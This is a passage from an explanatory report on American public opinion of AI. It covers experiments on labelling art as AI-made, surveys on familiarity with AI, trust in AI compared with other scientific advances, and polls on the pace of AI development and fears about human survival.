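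Seeing good AI art might also improve people's opinion of AI itself. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 470 Americans. Some participants saw a Midjourney picture credited to AI, others saw one credited to a fictitious artist called Mika J. Baker, and a control group saw no picture. Everyone then said whether they accepted AI as an artist, whether they thought it could plan or feel, how threatening they found it, and what they thought of careers in art.

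The AI label lowered appreciation of the pictures from 4.93 to 4.32 out of seven, a standardised effect size of 0.47. It had no significant effect on the other answers, including acceptance of AI as an artist, which averaged 2.66 out of seven among people who saw an AI-labelled picture and 2.36 in the control group. With about 155 people per group, the team could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.3 or more, so it may have missed smaller ones.

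Among people who saw the AI label, those who liked the picture more were also more willing to accept AI as an artist (a correlation of 0.49). There was almost no link when the pictures carried Baker's name. Malecki and colleagues suggest that AI art may change minds only if viewers think it is good. However, the same pattern would appear if liking the picture changed nobody's mind, because people who already reject the idea of an AI artist have a reason to mark down a picture labelled as AI but not one credited to Baker.

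Suppose liking the picture did cause all of the link. Individual acceptance scores had a spread of 1.58 points, so raising someone's appreciation by a full standard deviation would raise their acceptance by

0.49 × 1.58 = 0.77 points.

That would bring the average to about 3.4, still below the midpoint of four.

### Does familiarity help?

Seeing one picture is very little exposure, and regular use of AI might do more. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults from an opt-in panel in May 2024. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT had more favourable views on all four of the team's seven-point measures:

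| Measure | Users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Support for developing AI further | +0.86 |
| Belief that the benefits outweigh the risks | +0.65 |
| Expectation of good effects on areas such as jobs and health care | +0.53 |
| Concern about eight possible outcomes, such as faked election audio | −0.26 |

Users were much more supportive than non-users but only slightly less worried. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still worry that others will use AI to fake a candidate's voice.

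This survey can't show that using AI changed anyone's views, since people who expect little good from it have less reason to try it. Palm and colleagues' models adjust for gender, education, income and several attitudes, but not for age. In the experiment by Malecki and colleagues, previous experience with generative AI did not significantly change the label effect.

Americans as a whole also haven't become fonder of AI as more of them have used it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Yet HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share expecting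 AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year. Research!America also found that the share who saw AI as a risk grew between 2020 and 2026.

These trends don't rule out a benefit from familiarity, because the benefit would be small for the country as a whole. If using AI raised each new user's support by the full 0.86 points, an increase of 22 percentage points in the share of users would raise average support by only

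0.22 × 0.86 = 0.19 points.

A few months of bad news about AI could easily outweigh that. Opinion of AI entertainment can also move in both directions, as Luminate's figures for music did between 2025 and 2026.

### Which objections would a better tool answer?

Nobody can run a label experiment on a tool that doesn't exist yet. The following table is therefore inference from what people seem to object to now:

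| Objection | What a more capable tool would change | Likely effect on the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The work is bad | It would make fewer mistakes and have a less generic style | Weaker |
| It took no effort | It would need less time and less human help | Unchanged or stronger |
| There is no person behind it | Nothing, unless people come to believe that AI has feelings | Mostly unchanged |
| Artists didn't consent | Nothing, unless the developer licenses its training data | Unchanged |
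| It takes artists' jobs | It could do more of their work | Stronger |
| Creativity should belong to humans | It would leave fewer things that only humans can do | Stronger among people who believe this |

Better output would clearly address only the complaints about quality. Some evidence suggests that improvement could make other objections worse. RJ Palmer's tweet, which lowered support for AI art, was alarming partly because the new generator's pictures looked human-made. Students in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues also favoured human illustrators more strongly when they read that a good AI model might replace those illustrators, though some may simply have been voting to save jobs.

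The prediction about effort is less certain. The students thought the fictional SuperPainter had worked harder than ordinary AI, and they rated its paintings as more creative. A developer could use this by telling people how long its system spent on a picture, but it would have to persuade them that computing time counts as effort.

More capable tools will also make AI work harder to recognise. People can't rate a novel or song lower for being AI-made if they think a human made it, so AI work could sell better even if attitudes to AI don't improve.

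### Speeches, loans and medical treatment

In its June 2025 survey, Pew Research Center asked about AI in five situations outside the arts. As with the painting and the song, people imagined finding out afterwards that AI had been involved:

| Situation | More negative | No change |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped write a political candidate's speech that they liked | 71% | 25% |
| AI would decide whether they got a loan | 57% | 35% |
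| AI wrote a news article that they found informative | 56% | 36% |
| AI recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% |
| They had been talking to an AI chatbot in customer service | 41% | 53% |

The painting, at 49%, falls in the middle of this range, and the song, at 38%, just below it. Art therefore doesn't provoke an unusually strong or weak reaction. People may object for different reasons in each case, but Pew didn't ask respondents why.

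The reaction to the candidate's speech is surprising because AI only helped to write it, and people usually object less to AI that assists than to AI that replaces someone. But Pew asked whether respondents would like the candidate less, not the speech. Voters use a speech to judge what a candidate believes, which is harder when the words aren't the candidate's own. Human speechwriters raise the same problem, and it would be useful to know how many people would like a candidate less for having one. The reaction is more like the loss of trust in people who disclose using AI at work than the effect of labeling a painting as AI-made.

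Loan decisions also differ from art in that they give AI power over the applicant. People can ignore an AI painting they dislike, but an applicant refused a loan may not be able to buy a house. The stakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because medical treatment can matter more than a loan, and fewer people reacted badly to AI's use in it.

One difference is that the medical question mentions a doctor, whereas in the loan question AI makes the decision. People may also see more to gain from AI in medicine. Pew found that 13% of people would feel better about the medical situation, the largest share for any situation it asked about, while only 3% would like the political candidate more. A customer who gets a refund may not care whether a person or AI arranged it.

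The results suggest that some of the same attitudes affect reactions to art and to other uses of AI. White adults were the most likely to react badly to the news article (62%), followed by Asian (51%), Hispanic (44%) and Black adults (42%), which is nearly the same pattern as for the painting. A general attitude to AI could explain this, but people might also object to each use for separate reasons.

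People also want human supervision of AI outside film and music. Rutgers reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI alone decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. About half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) would keep AI out of such choices altogether. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, which covers 251 studies, also reports more support for AI that adds to people's abilities than for AI that replaces their judgement.

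### AI compared with other scientific advances

People might distrust any new technology, whether or not it involves AI. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,491 American adults from a panel recruited by probability sampling. In spring 2024, they randomly assigned participants to read three short texts about AI or three about other scientific advances. Participants then rated their trust in each advance:

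| Field | AI text | Other text | Lower trust in AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 |

In Brookings' summary of the experiment, *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, the researchers suggest that AI can feel unnatural in a subject as personal as love, but that in medicine it might find treatments humans wouldn't have thought of. This would fit the idea that people value art as communication between humans, since they presumably want a human partner in romance too.

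However, the texts differ in more than whether they mention AI. The text about babies reports a discovery, and trusting it mostly means believing it. Trusting a product like Replika could mean depending on it for company, so a reader could believe everything in the Replika text and still not trust the chatbot.

The medical texts make the fairest comparison because both describe new technologies for dealing with cancer, though a detection algorithm and a drug differ in other ways. These texts also produced the smallest gap, so the distrust caused by AI itself may be closer to 0.23 standard deviations than to 1.22. The label effect in the 16 writing experiments is about the same size, but the match may be a coincidence, since trusting an advance isn't the same as liking a story.

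Nikolova and Angrisani also asked how well participants understood each advance, how much it could benefit humanity, and whether it made them afraid or excited. Of these four factors, fear best accounted for the gap in language, lower excitement for the gap in medicine, and doubts about the benefits for the gap in relationships. Understanding accounted for little of the gap in any field. People who had followed AI news before the experiment were about as distrustful as those who hadn't. The researchers randomly assigned only the texts, so they can't be sure that any of these feelings caused the distrust, but the results give little support to the idea that explaining AI better would remove it.

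### Ability and good intentions

A more capable system gives people less reason to doubt that it can do a job, but they may still doubt that it will do the job in their interests. In August 2023, researchers surveyed 1,506 American adults about both questions, for generative AI in education, health care and the creative arts. Participants generally rated AI's ability higher than its benevolence, meaning whether it would act in the best interests of the people it served. They rated tools for making art as highly capable but not very benevolent. One participant explained that many of these tools had used online artists' work without consent.

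Participants who were more familiar with AI saw it as more benevolent in the creative arts but less benevolent in education, so the effect of familiarity may depend on the field. Some of the doubt about AI's benevolence is probably about its developers, since people may find it odd to ask whether software means well.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people inferred moral qualities from a machine's intelligence, including the motivation to act morally. If they do the same with real products, a developer could increase trust in its system's intentions merely by making the system smarter.

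The two findings are compatible, because people may consider a more intelligent machine more moral than a less intelligent one and still trust its intelligence more than its morals. It is hard to say which tendency would matter more as AI improves. A system that could do almost anything might seem wiser to some people and more dangerous to others.

### The pace of AI and human survival

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre, surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were happy with the pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% against 54%). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too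 quickly* (2026) reports that 63% gave the same answer in February. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Many people also worry that AI threatens human survival, though the share depends heavily on the question. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, in a May and June survey of 3,008 by The Argument, an American magazine.

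Only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that AI will kill everyone. Perhaps they think the danger is distant, or that voting can't prevent it. They may also have thought very little about the question before the pollster asked it.

Improvements in AI can't fully explain the rise in worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw AI improve over those years, so politics, or the news sources each group follows, must have affected how they responded.

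These findings don't predict how people will judge AI art. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control can still enjoy a Midjourney landscape, and a painter who hates image generators may think talk of extinction is silly. Both kinds of distrust seem to include a wish to protect human work and keep people in charge. In the AP-NORC survey, eight in ten adults wanted the US government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

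### How far can the findings on art be extended?

Several patterns in how people judge AI art also appear in other fields. People like a speech's author or a news article less when they learn that AI was involved, and they trust AI advances less than other advances, even in medicine. They prefer AI that helps a person to AI that takes over the work. They also worry about lost jobs in many fields, and more capable systems could replace more workers. Many people will therefore probably object to more capable systems, including ones that work well.

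The size of the reaction is much harder to predict, because people value art partly for where it came from. Few people look for human expression in a spreadsheet, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear penalty for practical suggestions labelled as AI work. People can also check whether a useful product works, so an AI system that caught cancers doctors had missed might earn trust in a way that an AI painter can't.

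Findings on art are probably a better guide to tasks in which people want to hear from a particular person or feel understood by one. These might include a wedding speech, a letter of condolence or a conversation with a therapist. In the August 2023 survey, participants gave AI therapy the lowest ratings of any health care task, for both ability and benevolence. Applying the art findings to these tasks is still an inference, since a patient who gets better might come to value an AI therapist more than a viewer values an AI picture.

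Attitudes to AI art offer very little guidance on how people will judge systems that act on their own for days, such as those managing a company's money or running its computers. A finished picture can't do anything after the viewer judges it, but someone deciding whether to trust an autonomous system has to consider what it might do next and whether anyone could stop it. Research on public attitudes has barely addressed this question. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, empirical studies have almost ignored artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Most of the 251 studies it covers are also surveys, so they mainly record what people say about uses of AI they may never have encountered.

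Distrust may also affect politics more than it affects use. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, says that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us", but remain worried about letting it make important decisions. An employee whose company requires an AI system can't easily refuse to use it, but can vote for a candidate who promises to regulate it. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
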